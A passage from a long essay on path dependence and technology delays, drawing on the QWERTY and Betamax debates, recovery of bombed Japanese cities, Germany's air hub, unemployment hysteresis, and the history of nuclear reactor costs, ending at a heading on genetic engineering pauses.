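- In the third, the mistake was avoidable: a better and workable option existed, someone knew of it or could have found out, and people still did not take it.

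They think that only avoidable mistakes count against markets, and that such mistakes are rare because whoever spots one can profit by correcting it. They take an example from Arthur's 1989 article in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B. Everyone therefore chooses A, although B would be worth more once enough people used it. An owner of B who knew this could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model has no such owner because he assumed that both technologies were open to all.

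Their historical case is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA released a machine using the rival VHS format, whose larger cassette held more tape and could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was ahead within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Arthur had cited the same contest as one that early luck decided, possibly in favour of the worse format. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument here, since Betamax had the early lead and still lost.

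### The replies

Arthur wrote to Liebowitz and Margolis that they had misread his payoffs, which depend on how many people have already adopted a technology, not on how many eventually will. Under those payoffs, early adopters gain nothing when others adopt later, so correctly predicting later adoption gives them no reason to choose B. This doesn't answer the objection that a technology's owner could pay people to adopt it early. Much later, Arthur responded to the economist Neil Kay, who had argued that QWERTY would win every time if history were rerun. Arthur insisted that the real question is whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes at all, whatever the truth about one keyboard. His Story Is Bunk's *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013) reproduces his remarks.

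David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied at greater length. Path dependence, as he defined it, need not involve a mistake. Showing it requires finding a moment when several stable paths were open, and showing that one was selected with little weight given to the consequences that interest us now. He also thought the critics had the burden of proof backwards. Economic theory does not guarantee that the best option wins when there are increasing returns, so people who believe it did win should have to show it.

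David was answering, among others, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. He is right that a company might sensibly keep QWERTY when most typists know QWERTY, even if everyone would be better off with something else. But a company that size could have captured a good part of the 20 to 40 percent gain in speed that Dvorak's admirers claimed, and its failure to try is some evidence that the gain was never that large. David's claim that efficiency was beside the point is also hard to reconcile with his original article, in which he called QWERTY the wrong system and italicized "wrong".

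Another economist, Brad DeLong, accepted that nobody knows which keyboard is better and saw that as the real failure. He argued that any decent mechanism for choosing standards would have revealed the answer after more than a century. A simpler explanation for the uncertainty is that the difference is too small for anyone to pay for a proper trial.

QWERTY is weak evidence that early chance leads to expensive mistakes, but much better evidence that a design can outlast its original purpose by more than a century when people and equipment have to match. It may have lasted partly because the alternatives were hardly better, and if so, we can learn little from it about whether something much worse would also last. The history of the video recorder suggests that a clearly better rival can overcome an early lead, at least where someone owns the rival and stands to profit.

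That protection is missing in many of the cases that matter for the long-term future. Liebowitz and Margolis list the usual reasons to doubt that a known improvement will happen: some markets do not exist, some of the people affected cannot coordinate, and some have not been born. For example, no investor can fund a better constitution and recoup the cost from the people who will live under it in 2150. David thought nuclear reactors were a more important example than keyboards, and there too, buyers alone did not make the choice.

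### What a delay does to the odds

If nobody touches the urn for ten years, the odds don't change. But if someone adds a second red ball in that time, red's chance of ending up in the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. If someone instead brings the urn to ten balls of each colour, the odds stay even, but a lopsided result becomes much less likely because each early draw changes the mix less.

The same holds for Arthur's model. With the payoffs used above, A's chance of taking the market depends on what has changed by the time the contest starts:

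| Change during the delay | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| None except the date | 50% |
| A gains one adopter in advance | 67% |
| A gains two adopters in advance | 83% |
| 60 percent of those arriving are now R types | 77% |
| A becomes worth 2 points more to everybody | 67% |

Small changes can have large effects here because a technology needs only a small lead to lock in. If it needed a lead of three hundred adopters, one early adopter would hardly matter, but a 60 percent majority of R types would make A almost certain to win. Someone who hopes to change the result by waiting would therefore want to know how soon the contest locks in and what will be different when it starts.

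A delay can also come in the middle of a contest. If A is one adopter ahead and everyone pauses, A's chance of winning stays at 67 percent. If only the R types have to stop, and two S types adopt B in the meantime, B moves one ahead and A's chance falls to 33 percent. Once one side has locked in, a pause for everyone doesn't change who wins.

Waiting may also change what people know. In five years, people might be able to foresee that they would regret a choice, even if nobody could foresee it this year. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, that would turn a second-degree mistake into an avoidable one. But a delay helps much only if laboratory tests or small trials can reveal the important facts before the technology is widely used. The technologies Arthur describes get better largely because people use them. He mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the first designs had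 spent time in the air, and engineers would have learned much less from five years in which nobody flew.

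## Bombed cities and deep recessions: when an interrupted path resumes

In Arthur's model, a pause doesn't change the outcome of a contest that one side has already won. Real interruptions usually have other effects too, such as destroying buildings, scattering people, closing firms and giving rivals time to grow. Economists have studied such shocks in cities, which have long population records, and in national economies, which offer hundreds of recessions to compare. Bombed cities mostly regained their old places among other cities, but after deep recessions, output has more often stayed below its old path.

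### Japanese cities after 1945

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the residents homeless. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the bombing to test what determines the size of a city. If sizes drift at random, a city that loses a third of its people should carry on from the lower level. If people live in a city mainly because others do, a large enough shock might send it into permanent decline. If harbours, rivers and flat land determine its size, it should grow back.

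Their sample was the 303 cities with more than 30,000 people in 1925. About four-fifths escaped almost untouched, and luck strongly influenced which ones did. American planners left Kyoto alone because they feared that destroying it would stiffen Japanese resistance. They bombed Nagasaki only because cloud hid their first target, Kokura.

Davis and Weinstein tested whether cities' growth from 1940 to 1947 predicted their growth from 1947 to 1960. A coefficient of 0 would mean that wartime losses were permanent, and −1 that cities fully recovered. Because wartime growth also reflected things other than bombing, they used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per head. The first estimate was −1.05, which implies a full recovery. Fast-growing cities might have been bombed more heavily, so Davis and Weinstein also adjusted for prewar growth. The coefficient was then −0.76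 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965.

The typical city was therefore back on its pre-war path within twenty years. The margin of error on the 1965 figure allows for a recovery of only about 70 percent, but it rules out no recovery at all. Reconstruction money explains little of the recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

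Most of the missing residents had fled rather than died, and their return does not necessarily mean they thought the place was a good one for a city. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests because the atomic bombs killed at least 20.8 percent of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5 percent in Nagasaki, survivors faced discrimination, and neighbouring cities of similar size could have absorbed them. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima did so a little more slowly than most cities.

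Davis and Weinstein credit geography above all. Regional population density in 1600, when Japan had about a tenth of its modern population, has a correlation of 0.76 with density in 1998. They admit that Japan may be unusual, because its mountains leave few good sites for a large city.

*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that Hiroshima's internal layout had recovered within five years of the atomic bombing. Geography can't explain why people rebuilt the same city centre. In the paper's model, they went back because they wanted to be near other people and expected the others to return too. The model also has a second stable outcome in which the centre never comes back. So a recovery doesn't prove that only one outcome was possible, because everyone may simply have expected the same one.

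A bombed city's recovery can depend heavily on what happens after the destruction. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's did, while those in East Germany did not.

Even in Japan, some effects of the bombing lasted. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025), in *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism*, found that it changed how people voted. Commemorating the dead as martyrs helped the political right, while the physical destruction lastingly reduced support for war. The researchers estimate that without the bombing of urban areas, the Liberal Democratic Party would have won the two-thirds majority in the lower house that it needs as a first step towards revising the pacifist constitution. If the destination includes who holds power and what people value, these cities did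 not fully return to their earlier path, even though they regained their size.

### The air hub that stayed in Frankfurt

In 1937 Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe and handled 30.8 percent of Germany's air passengers. Frankfurt handled 9.5 percent, about as many as Munich, Hamburg or Cologne. After the war, the new border left Berlin some 200 kilometres inside East German territory. By 1988 the two airports' shares had roughly reversed, with Frankfurt handling 36.5 percent of West German passengers and West Berlin 8.4 percent.

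Germany reunited in 1990, and the next year its parliament voted to move back to Berlin. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, tracked the ten main airports up to 2002 and found no sign that the air hub was returning too. Berlin's share was falling slightly.

Frankfurt's start owed something to chance. In 1948 the American military chose it as its European air terminal, which made it the main base for the Berlin airlift, and it gained a second runway. But it might also have become the better site, in which case its lead would say nothing about path dependence. Redding and colleagues tested this in several ways:

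- They looked at other western European countries and found that the leading airport of 1937 was still the leading one in 2002, and was in the largest city, in every case but Germany's.
- They counted only passengers who had started their journeys within 50 kilometres of the airport, and Frankfurt's lead disappeared: it had 4.6 million of them in 2002 and Berlin had 5.1 million, although Frankfurt had nearly 24 million departing passengers in all.
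- They estimated what moving the hub would do to profits, and found the differences between cities small beside the cost of building a new one.

On their figures, an extra 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in total, even at a generous profit of €10 per passenger. Berlin's planned terminals were to cost around €2 billion and would have been at best a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. Frankfurt therefore remains the hub largely because it already is one. Its many connecting flights attract transfer passengers, who in turn sustain those flights.

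### Towns that outlived their rapids

A portage is a place where travellers have to carry a boat or its cargo overland, usually around rapids. In the American South, many portages lay on the fall line, where rivers drop from the uplands to the coastal plain. Tobacco growers upstream of Richmond, Virginia, floated their crop down to the falls of the James River, which ocean-going ships could not pass. Trade grew there, followed by banks and other services.

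Canals, locks and railways made this work unnecessary in the nineteenth century. In 1880 the average fall-line county still had 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs along its river, but by 1930 it had 2.6 percent.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, compared these sites with other places in the same river basins. In 2000, counties within 15 miles of a portage site were about two and a half times as densely populated as otherwise similar ones (a difference of 0.91 in the natural log of density). The towns had not shrunk relative to other places after portage ended, and if anything, people had become more concentrated in them.

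City sizes along the fall line fit the explanation well. Rapids interrupted more trade on rivers that drained a larger area upstream, and a 10 percent larger area is associated with about 4 percent higher population density at the portage site today. Augusta, on the large Savannah River, is roughly ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, on the much smaller Ogeechee. The Mississippi is so big that it crosses the fall line without forming rapids, and there is no city at that point.

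Bleakley and Lin found little evidence that people stayed in portage towns because earlier generations had left houses and roads too valuable to abandon. These towns have a smaller share of very old housing than other places do, and their house prices are normal for towns of their density. Bleakley and Lin cannot rule out some large asset that they did not measure, but they think a coordination problem explains more. People want to live near other people and don't much mind where. The rapids originally determined where they gathered, and nobody has had a reason to choose a different place since.

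### What separates recovery from permanent change

The Japanese results support geography and the American results support history, but they are compatible because each shock left enough for people to gather around. After the bombing, the Japanese cities still had the advantages of their sites. The American cities were still standing when the railways made their original advantage obsolete. Berlin lost its hub because a rival had time to build one.

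| Case | What the shock took away | What drew activity afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Buildings and people, within a few years | The old sites, and the expectation that others would return | Old relative sizes within 20 years |
| Germany's air hub | Berlin's easy access to the West, for over 40 years | Frankfurt's runways and connecting flights | A new hub, which stayed |
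| Portage towns | The original reason for the town, permanently | The town itself | The old town, which stayed |

Fixed geography makes recovery more likely where sites differ greatly. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's varied terrain may explain why its cities recovered so reliably, whereas many sites on the flat land they studied would have served equally well. A permanent change is possible only if more than one pattern is stable. If Berlin had been the only city that could support a hub, the airlines would have returned once they could.

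Sunk investment, money already spent that nobody can recover, can prevent a move or make it last. It means a larger shock is needed to dislodge an existing hub, but once the airlines had invested in Frankfurt, it also kept them there. In Redding and colleagues' analysis, a temporary shock has a permanent effect only if it is bad enough to make moving worth the cost and then fades enough that either place could serve as the hub.

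They also point out that people look ahead before making such investments. In the 1980s fewer than 10 percent of West Germans expected to see reunification in their lifetimes. An airline that had expected Berlin to reopen within two years would have had much less reason to build up Frankfurt. The expected length of an interruption can therefore matter as much as its actual length.

### Hysteresis in unemployment

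National economies have no harbours to pull them back, but economists long assumed that unemployment had a natural rate to which it would return after a shock. Unemployment in Western Europe made this hard to believe. The British rate never rose above 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by the mid-1980s it was over 12 percent. American unemployment fell from 9.7 percent in 1982 to 7.3 percent in 1985, while French unemployment rose from 8.7 to 10.7 percent.

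Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, proposed that high unemployment had raised the natural rate of unemployment. They divided workers into insiders, who have jobs, and outsiders, who want them. Suppose a firm with 100 workers lays off ten in a recession. When demand returns, the remaining 90 bargain for a wage that keeps their own jobs safe, and have no particular reason to accept less so that the firm can rehire the other ten. The firm stays at 90 workers, and the next recession starts from that level. In a companion paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), they also suggest that the long-term unemployed may put less downward pressure on wages than the recently unemployed.

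In the strict sense, hysteresis means that a shock never fades. If each year's unemployment depends only on the previous year's, the coefficient linking the two must be 1. Blanchard and Summers estimated it at 0.93 for Britain and 0.90 for the United States over about a century. With those figures, a rise of four percentage points would still be about two points after ten years in Britain, and 1.4 points in the United States. Blanchard and Summers use "hysteresis" loosely enough to include shocks that fade this slowly.

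Hysteresis of this kind differs from lock-in because a strong push in the other direction can undo the effect, although removing the original cause may not be enough. US unemployment stayed very high for a decade after 1929, then fell drastically in 1939 and 1940, a drop that Blanchard and Summers attribute mostly to increased demand.

### How often output returns to its old trend

A country can recover from a recession by regaining its previous level of output, which most do within a few years, or by returning to the path it would have followed without the recession. *Financial Crises and Economic Activity* (Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper, 2009) studied 40 banking crises since 1980 and found that output typically took several years to recover from the contraction. An economy can regain its previous output and still be 10 percent below its old trend.

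The lasting losses of 5 to 15 percent given earlier come from Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008), which also found that output made up part of the loss after a civil war but showed no significant rebound after a financial crisis. The partial recovery after civil wars is a little like that of the bombed cities, since war destroys things that people know how to replace. A banking crisis can do more lasting harm even when it leaves every factory standing.

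According to the IMF, Cerra and Saxena used data for 1974 to 2012 to extend the result to all types of recession, including those that followed small economic policy mistakes. In *Inflation and Activity*, Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015) counted cases instead of averaging losses, using 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies over fifty years. Output stayed below its earlier trend in about two-thirds of them. In roughly half of those, growth was also slower, so the gap kept widening.

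A permanent loss is common but not inevitable. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates without making up the lost output. Turkey, however, returned to its old trend after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico rose above its old trend after 1994. The 2008 crisis seems to have been among the worst kind. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Is recovery a myth?* reports that it permanently lowered the growth rate as well as the level of output, mainly because productivity grew so weakly.

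The 2020 recession went differently, at least in the United States, where unemployment rose to nearly 15 percent in April 2020 but was below 4 percent by the end of 2021. By 2023, US output was back on the path that forecasters had expected before the pandemic. Other countries did less well. Forecasters in 2021 expected the deepest lasting losses in poorer countries, partly because their governments had done less to support their economies, and in places that depended on tourism. In their review of research on hysteresis, Cerra, Fatás and Saxena argue that governments should act more forcefully in recessions for this reason. They add that hysteresis might also preserve gains, so that running an economy hot in good times would raise output permanently.

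### A lost year of growth

Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, except for one year when it does not grow. If it then grows by about 2.4 percent a year for five years, it is back on its old path by the sixth year. If it goes back to growing by 2 percent a year, it never catches up. In the last row of the table, growth falls to 1.8 percent after the lost year and stays there.

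| What happens | Income after 20 years | Total income lost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 148.6 | 0 |
| Loses a year, then catches up | 148.6 | about 6 |
| Loses a year, never catches up | 145.7 | about 49 |
| Loses a year, then grows at 1.8 percent | 140.3 | about 96 |

After 20 years, the economy that never catches up is 2 percent poorer than it would have been, or one year behind, a gap few people would notice. But over that time it has lost almost half a year's original income in total, about eight times as much as the economy that caught up. A small fall in the growth rate does more damage than the lost year, and that damage grows every year.

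### Did the recession cause the loss?

The main objection to this evidence from recessions is that slower long-run growth may cause the recession, even though the recession comes first. Suppose firms discover that a technology they were relying on has few improvements left in it. They cut investment at once, some banks fail because they lent on the basis of the old forecasts, and a recession follows. Output then stays below its old trend because the technology can no longer sustain that trend, and preventing the recession would not have changed this.

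Cerra and Saxena themselves report that growth forecasts tend to be too optimistic before financial crises, which fits this account rather well. If people expected too much, some of the apparent loss is only the correction of that mistake.

Still, the objection can't easily explain all the evidence. Cerra and Saxena's estimates for financial crises held up when they dropped the assumption that crises strike independently of growth. In a later IMF article, they point out that output followed a similar pattern after crises in other countries, in answer to the related claim that weak American growth after 2008 had American causes, such as an ageing population. A small policy mistake is also weak evidence about the future of technology. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers looked separately at recessions that central banks had deliberately caused to reduce inflation. Many of these also left output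 below trend, although the central banks were not responding to bad news about productivity.

Recessions probably cause some of the lasting loss, though probably less than the raw figures suggest. The city studies are more reliable on this point because the bombing of Hiroshima and the arrival of railways in Georgia were not caused by economic weakness in Hiroshima or Augusta.

### Delaying something that does not exist yet

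People rebuilding a city know what stood there before. Redding and colleagues mention that roads, half-ruined buildings and property rights can guide reconstruction back to the old pattern. An unfinished technology has no former size or shape to return to. If a delayed version turns out like the one that would have come earlier, that will be because the same physical limits, the same demand and much the same knowledge led developers to it, much as harbours and plains drew people back to Japan's bombed cities.

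A chosen delay also leaves existing capital intact. If governments paused the training of larger AI models, the chips and published research would still be usable, so development might go faster after the pause than before it. That would resemble the economy in the table that catches up. But teams break up and skills fade during a pause, as later happened to the builders of nuclear reactors. A competitor who does not pause may also use the time as Frankfurt did, and an open-ended ban would give such a competitor more reason to invest than a pause with a credible end date.

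The city studies include one possible case of a late start. The fall line also runs through Oklahoma, where large-scale settlement by outsiders began only in 1889, after railways had taken over most of the river trade. Bleakley and Lin found no towns where the fall line crosses the rivers there, and suggest that the late and unusual settlement may be the reason. One state is thin evidence, but the contrast with Georgia is what a coordination explanation would predict. Augusta kept growing after it lost its river trade because the town had already formed, whereas settlers in Oklahoma arrived when there was no longer a reason to stop at the rapids and built their towns elsewhere.

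## Nuclear reactors: an early design that stuck and a slowdown that was not made up

In nuclear power's early rush, much of the world adopted a type of reactor that American engineers had developed for submarines. During the long slowdown that followed, the United States lost many of the people and firms that knew how to build these reactors. But American costs were already climbing while the industry was still busy, so the slowdown explains only part of what went wrong.

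### How a submarine engine became the standard

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. The main early alternatives used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combined a gas coolant with a graphite moderator. In the early 1950s nobody knew which design would produce the cheapest or safest electricity.

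The US Navy wanted an engine small enough for a submarine and chose the pressurised-water reactor, a type of light-water reactor. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The first full-scale civilian plant in the United States opened two years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that the Navy's team had adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier. In his 1990 article *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this work gave light-water reactors a large head start, and that they were entrenched by the time rival designs were ready for the market.

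Light water's lead did not look decisive at first. Britain and France were building gas-cooled reactors, which seemed poised to dominate during the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The US government then helped American manufacturers sell abroad by offering European utilities cheap loans and enriched uranium. At home, General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants in the mid-1960s at fixed "turnkey" prices, so the manufacturers paid for any cost overruns. Each sale added to experience with light water and made it a safer choice for the next buyer, much as in Arthur's model.

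France chose the imported design over one developed at home. The French atomic energy commission wanted to keep building its own gas-cooled graphite reactors, while the national utility, EDF, wanted larger reactors licensed from Westinghouse. Grubler (2009) recounts in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that EDF won in 1970. France had only three commercial graphite reactors by then. It went on to build 58 pressurised-water reactors and modelled the first ones on a plant in Pennsylvania.

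Cowan's evidence that light water was not clearly the best design is mostly engineering opinion, which rated it below its rivals. Arthur also wrote that engineers thought the gas-cooled reactor would have been superior given equal development, but the article he cited was by Harold Agnew, who ran a company that sold gas-cooled reactors. The claim is also hard to test, because the rivals never received equal development.

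Other reactor designs had discouraging results where they were tried. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors, but its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that costs also rose in Canada and India, which mostly built heavy-water reactors. So there is good evidence that the Navy's needs shaped the civilian market, but much weaker evidence that the market would have done better with another design.

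Starting civilian nuclear power ten years later might not have helped rival reactor designs. The Navy would have kept building water-cooled reactors, which might have extended their lead. The delay would have made the contest fairer only if governments had used it to build and run prototypes of the other designs.

### The dilemma of control

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a general problem with choices of this kind, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they discover the harmful effects, it has often become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

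*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people use it on a large scale. More years in the laboratory may therefore reveal little. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct. Nuclear power stations have long lead times and large scale, two of the things he identified as making a mature technology inflexible.

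American utilities did nearly the opposite of what he advised. Koomey and Hultman point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities rushed to order bigger reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before they had learned much from the smaller ones. Builders broke ground on many plants with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Even the fastest plants of the period took about five years, so a utility that started one a year would have been committed to five before the first produced any power. Utilities could have solved this by ordering more slowly, so that each round of orders drew on the last, but not by starting the whole industry later.

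In France, EDF built long series of identical reactors, which saved money but meant that a single design flaw could affect a whole series. Faulty reactor lids, for instance, required costly repairs across the fleet. But the flaw could be corrected, and Grubler found that average operating costs stayed flat despite such repairs.

### Why American orders collapsed

The American slowdown began before the accident that many people blame for it, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. American utilities made about 40 percent of all their reactor cancellations before that year, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

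Koomey and Hultman think slower growth in electricity demand was one of the most important causes. Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, which doubles it every decade. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 percent a year. A utility that had planned in 1973 for demand to double by 1983 would have seen it rise by only about a third. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more.

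Nuclear plants also became harder to finance. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes ten years to build and earns nothing until it opens. A 1978 law helped create competitive power markets, in which investors rather than customers had to pay for cost overruns.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue, by contrast, that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. The accident can't explain the cancellations that came before it, but it may well have influenced the 60 percent that came in 1979 or later. New safety rules raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction, though the effect was uneven. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was being built at the time, took only six years.

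Demand and finance probably explain why orders fell, and the accident probably made it harder for them to recover. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow demand growth among the reasons for the more recent decline. None of these was a result of the slowdown, and each would have reduced orders even if the industry had kept all its skills.

### Costs in countries that kept building

If lost practice were the main reason for high costs, costs should have fallen where building continued. The record is mixed:

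| Country | Earlier cost per kilowatt | Later cost per kilowatt | Construction after the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 after 1979 | Finished existing projects, then a long gap |
| France | About 4,200 francs in 1974 | About 14,500 francs for the last four reactors | Continued, but more slowly after 1981 |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 by the end of the 1970s | $2,200 to $5,700 from the 1980s | Continued |
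| South Korea | $3,527 for a reactor begun in 1972 | $1,690 for two begun in 1997 | Continued |

These figures are adjusted for inflation. The French ones include interest paid during construction, while the others are "overnight" costs, which exclude that interest as if the plant were built in a single night.

In the United States, construction times and costs rose as the industry gained experience. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose for each of the four standard designs that Americans built most, and for three of them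 the first plant was the cheapest.

One study traced 72 percent of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. These rose partly because of new safety rules, but also because designs kept changing during construction and engineers had too little time to finish drawings before the builders needed them.

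France had stable regulation, steady work, and a single buyer, EDF, with thousands of engineers. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers with clever improvements to save them for the next series of reactors. Yet Grubler estimates that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first. He mostly blames ever larger reactors and the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one. He calls this "forgetting by doing", as distinct from the more familiar forgetting that happens when work stops.

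The slowdown also contributed. French planners had expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. After 1981 they cut orders and slowed construction, partly to keep skilled workers employed. This preserved the industry but made each plant more expensive. It was closer to what Amodei calls pacing than to a stop.

Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from annual spending. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used figures the French national audit office published in 2012 and found that costs rose less than he had estimated, and that they fell among reactors of the same size and type. Koomey and colleagues object that the audit office left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including that money would raise the average cost but would steepen the trend only if more of it belonged to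 the later reactors.

South Korea is the best case for continuous building. By the figures in Pielke's article, costs there fell by about half in 25 years and then rose slightly with a larger model. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, attributes much of South Korea's success to starting with mature foreign designs and having one company design, build and run every plant.

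Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility and were not independently audited. They also object to counting the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, because their falling costs are a poor guide to the costs of plants many times larger. This second objection also bears on Lang (2017), *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, which finds that costs were falling rapidly until the late 1960s and that the disruption of this progress forfeited large benefits. If the early fall came mostly from moving beyond very small prototypes, there was less progress to disrupt than the paper suggests.

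Continuous building therefore seems to lower costs when the same organisation repeats the same design, as in South Korea and, on the more favourable figures, within each French series. It did not prevent cost increases in countries that kept changing designs, but it did change their energy supply. France got 76 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2008, whereas the United States got about 20 percent in 2019.

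### What Vogtle reveals about lost skills

In 2009 regulators in Georgia approved two new reactors at the Vogtle power station, using a Westinghouse design called the AP1000. The owners expected to pay $14 billion. The reactors were finished about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost around $35 billion, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of a nearly identical project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

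Lost skills account for some of this. In *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, Shirvan (2024) estimates that another pair of reactors at Vogtle would cost up to 40 percent less than the last pair, not counting interest. He attributes 65 percent of that saving, or about 26 percent of Vogtle's cost, to three problems he does not expect to recur: too few experienced staff, a new licensing process and an incomplete design. He ranks inexperience as the largest of the three, so it alone must account for between 9 and 26 percent of Vogtle's cost.

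Some of his other items, such as late deliveries from suppliers, may also result from the gap. But incomplete designs and bad management were familiar American mistakes well before the gap. Consultants to the Georgia regulator also found bad management at Vogtle. Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) has separate sections on imprudent management and deficient planning.

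Older American plants begun after 1970 exceeded their budgets by an average of 241 percent, excluding interest, according to a survey that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite. Vogtle's overrun was about 150 percent, and its cost per kilowatt, around $11,000, was no higher than that of the most expensive plants finished after 1979. After three decades of building almost nothing, the industry performed about as badly as it had when it stopped.

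China also built four AP1000s over roughly the same period. It had kept building other kinds of reactor and so had no shortage of experienced workers, but its first AP1000s took almost as long as Vogtle's. This suggests that the new design caused much of the delay in both countries.

China began a second series in 2019, while the United States did not repeat the design. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* that the reactors in China's second series were reaching construction milestones in 48 percent less time on average. Most were still unfinished, and faster construction does not prove lower cost, but this is the clearest sign of what the United States forgoes by not repeating a design. The harm from a gap in construction may come more from not building a second plant than from building a worse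 first one.

The industry also stayed committed to light-water reactors through the long slowdown, even though it lost much of its ability to build them. The AP1000 is a pressurised-water reactor, a type of light-water reactor, and is descended from the Navy's. Regulators knew how to license the type, and the existing plants, suppliers and fuel factories all suited it. According to Shirvan, American policymakers have lately given more of their subsidies to designs that do not use water, but water-cooled reactors still dominate the domestic and export markets.

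### New demand from data centres

Weak demand growth had helped to end the first wave of orders. By 2024 demand was growing quickly again, largely because of data centres, but this did not immediately produce new reactors. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports that Georgia Power planned to meet some of the new demand with fossil fuels, and that Vogtle's electricity would never be cheaper than the alternatives its owners could have chosen. In May 2024 the head of Georgia Power's parent company said he had no immediate plans for more reactors. S&P Global (2024) reported that Tim Echols, a Georgia regulator, said the state had "paid the learning curve for all of America", but that he would not vote for another reactor unless the federal government covered cost overruns.

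The technology companies first turned to existing plants. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed five years earlier, so that its owner could restart it. Plans for new plants followed. In October 2025 the US government and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors.

Lower American costs are still a forecast, since no large successor to Vogtle has yet opened. Shirvan estimates that repeating Vogtle with all its mistakes would cost $15,000 per kilowatt at 2024 prices, and that the next pair of reactors on the same site would cost between $8,300 and $10,375. In Spangler and colleagues' more cautious scenario, the next two-reactor plant would cost $10,000 per kilowatt and take seven years, and the one two plants later would cost $6,200 and take five and a half. They call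 these projections academic and warn investors not to rely on them. The projected savings depend on owners building without long gaps between projects and on builders carrying lessons from each site to the next.

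## Two pauses in genetic engineering: one lifted, one that hardened

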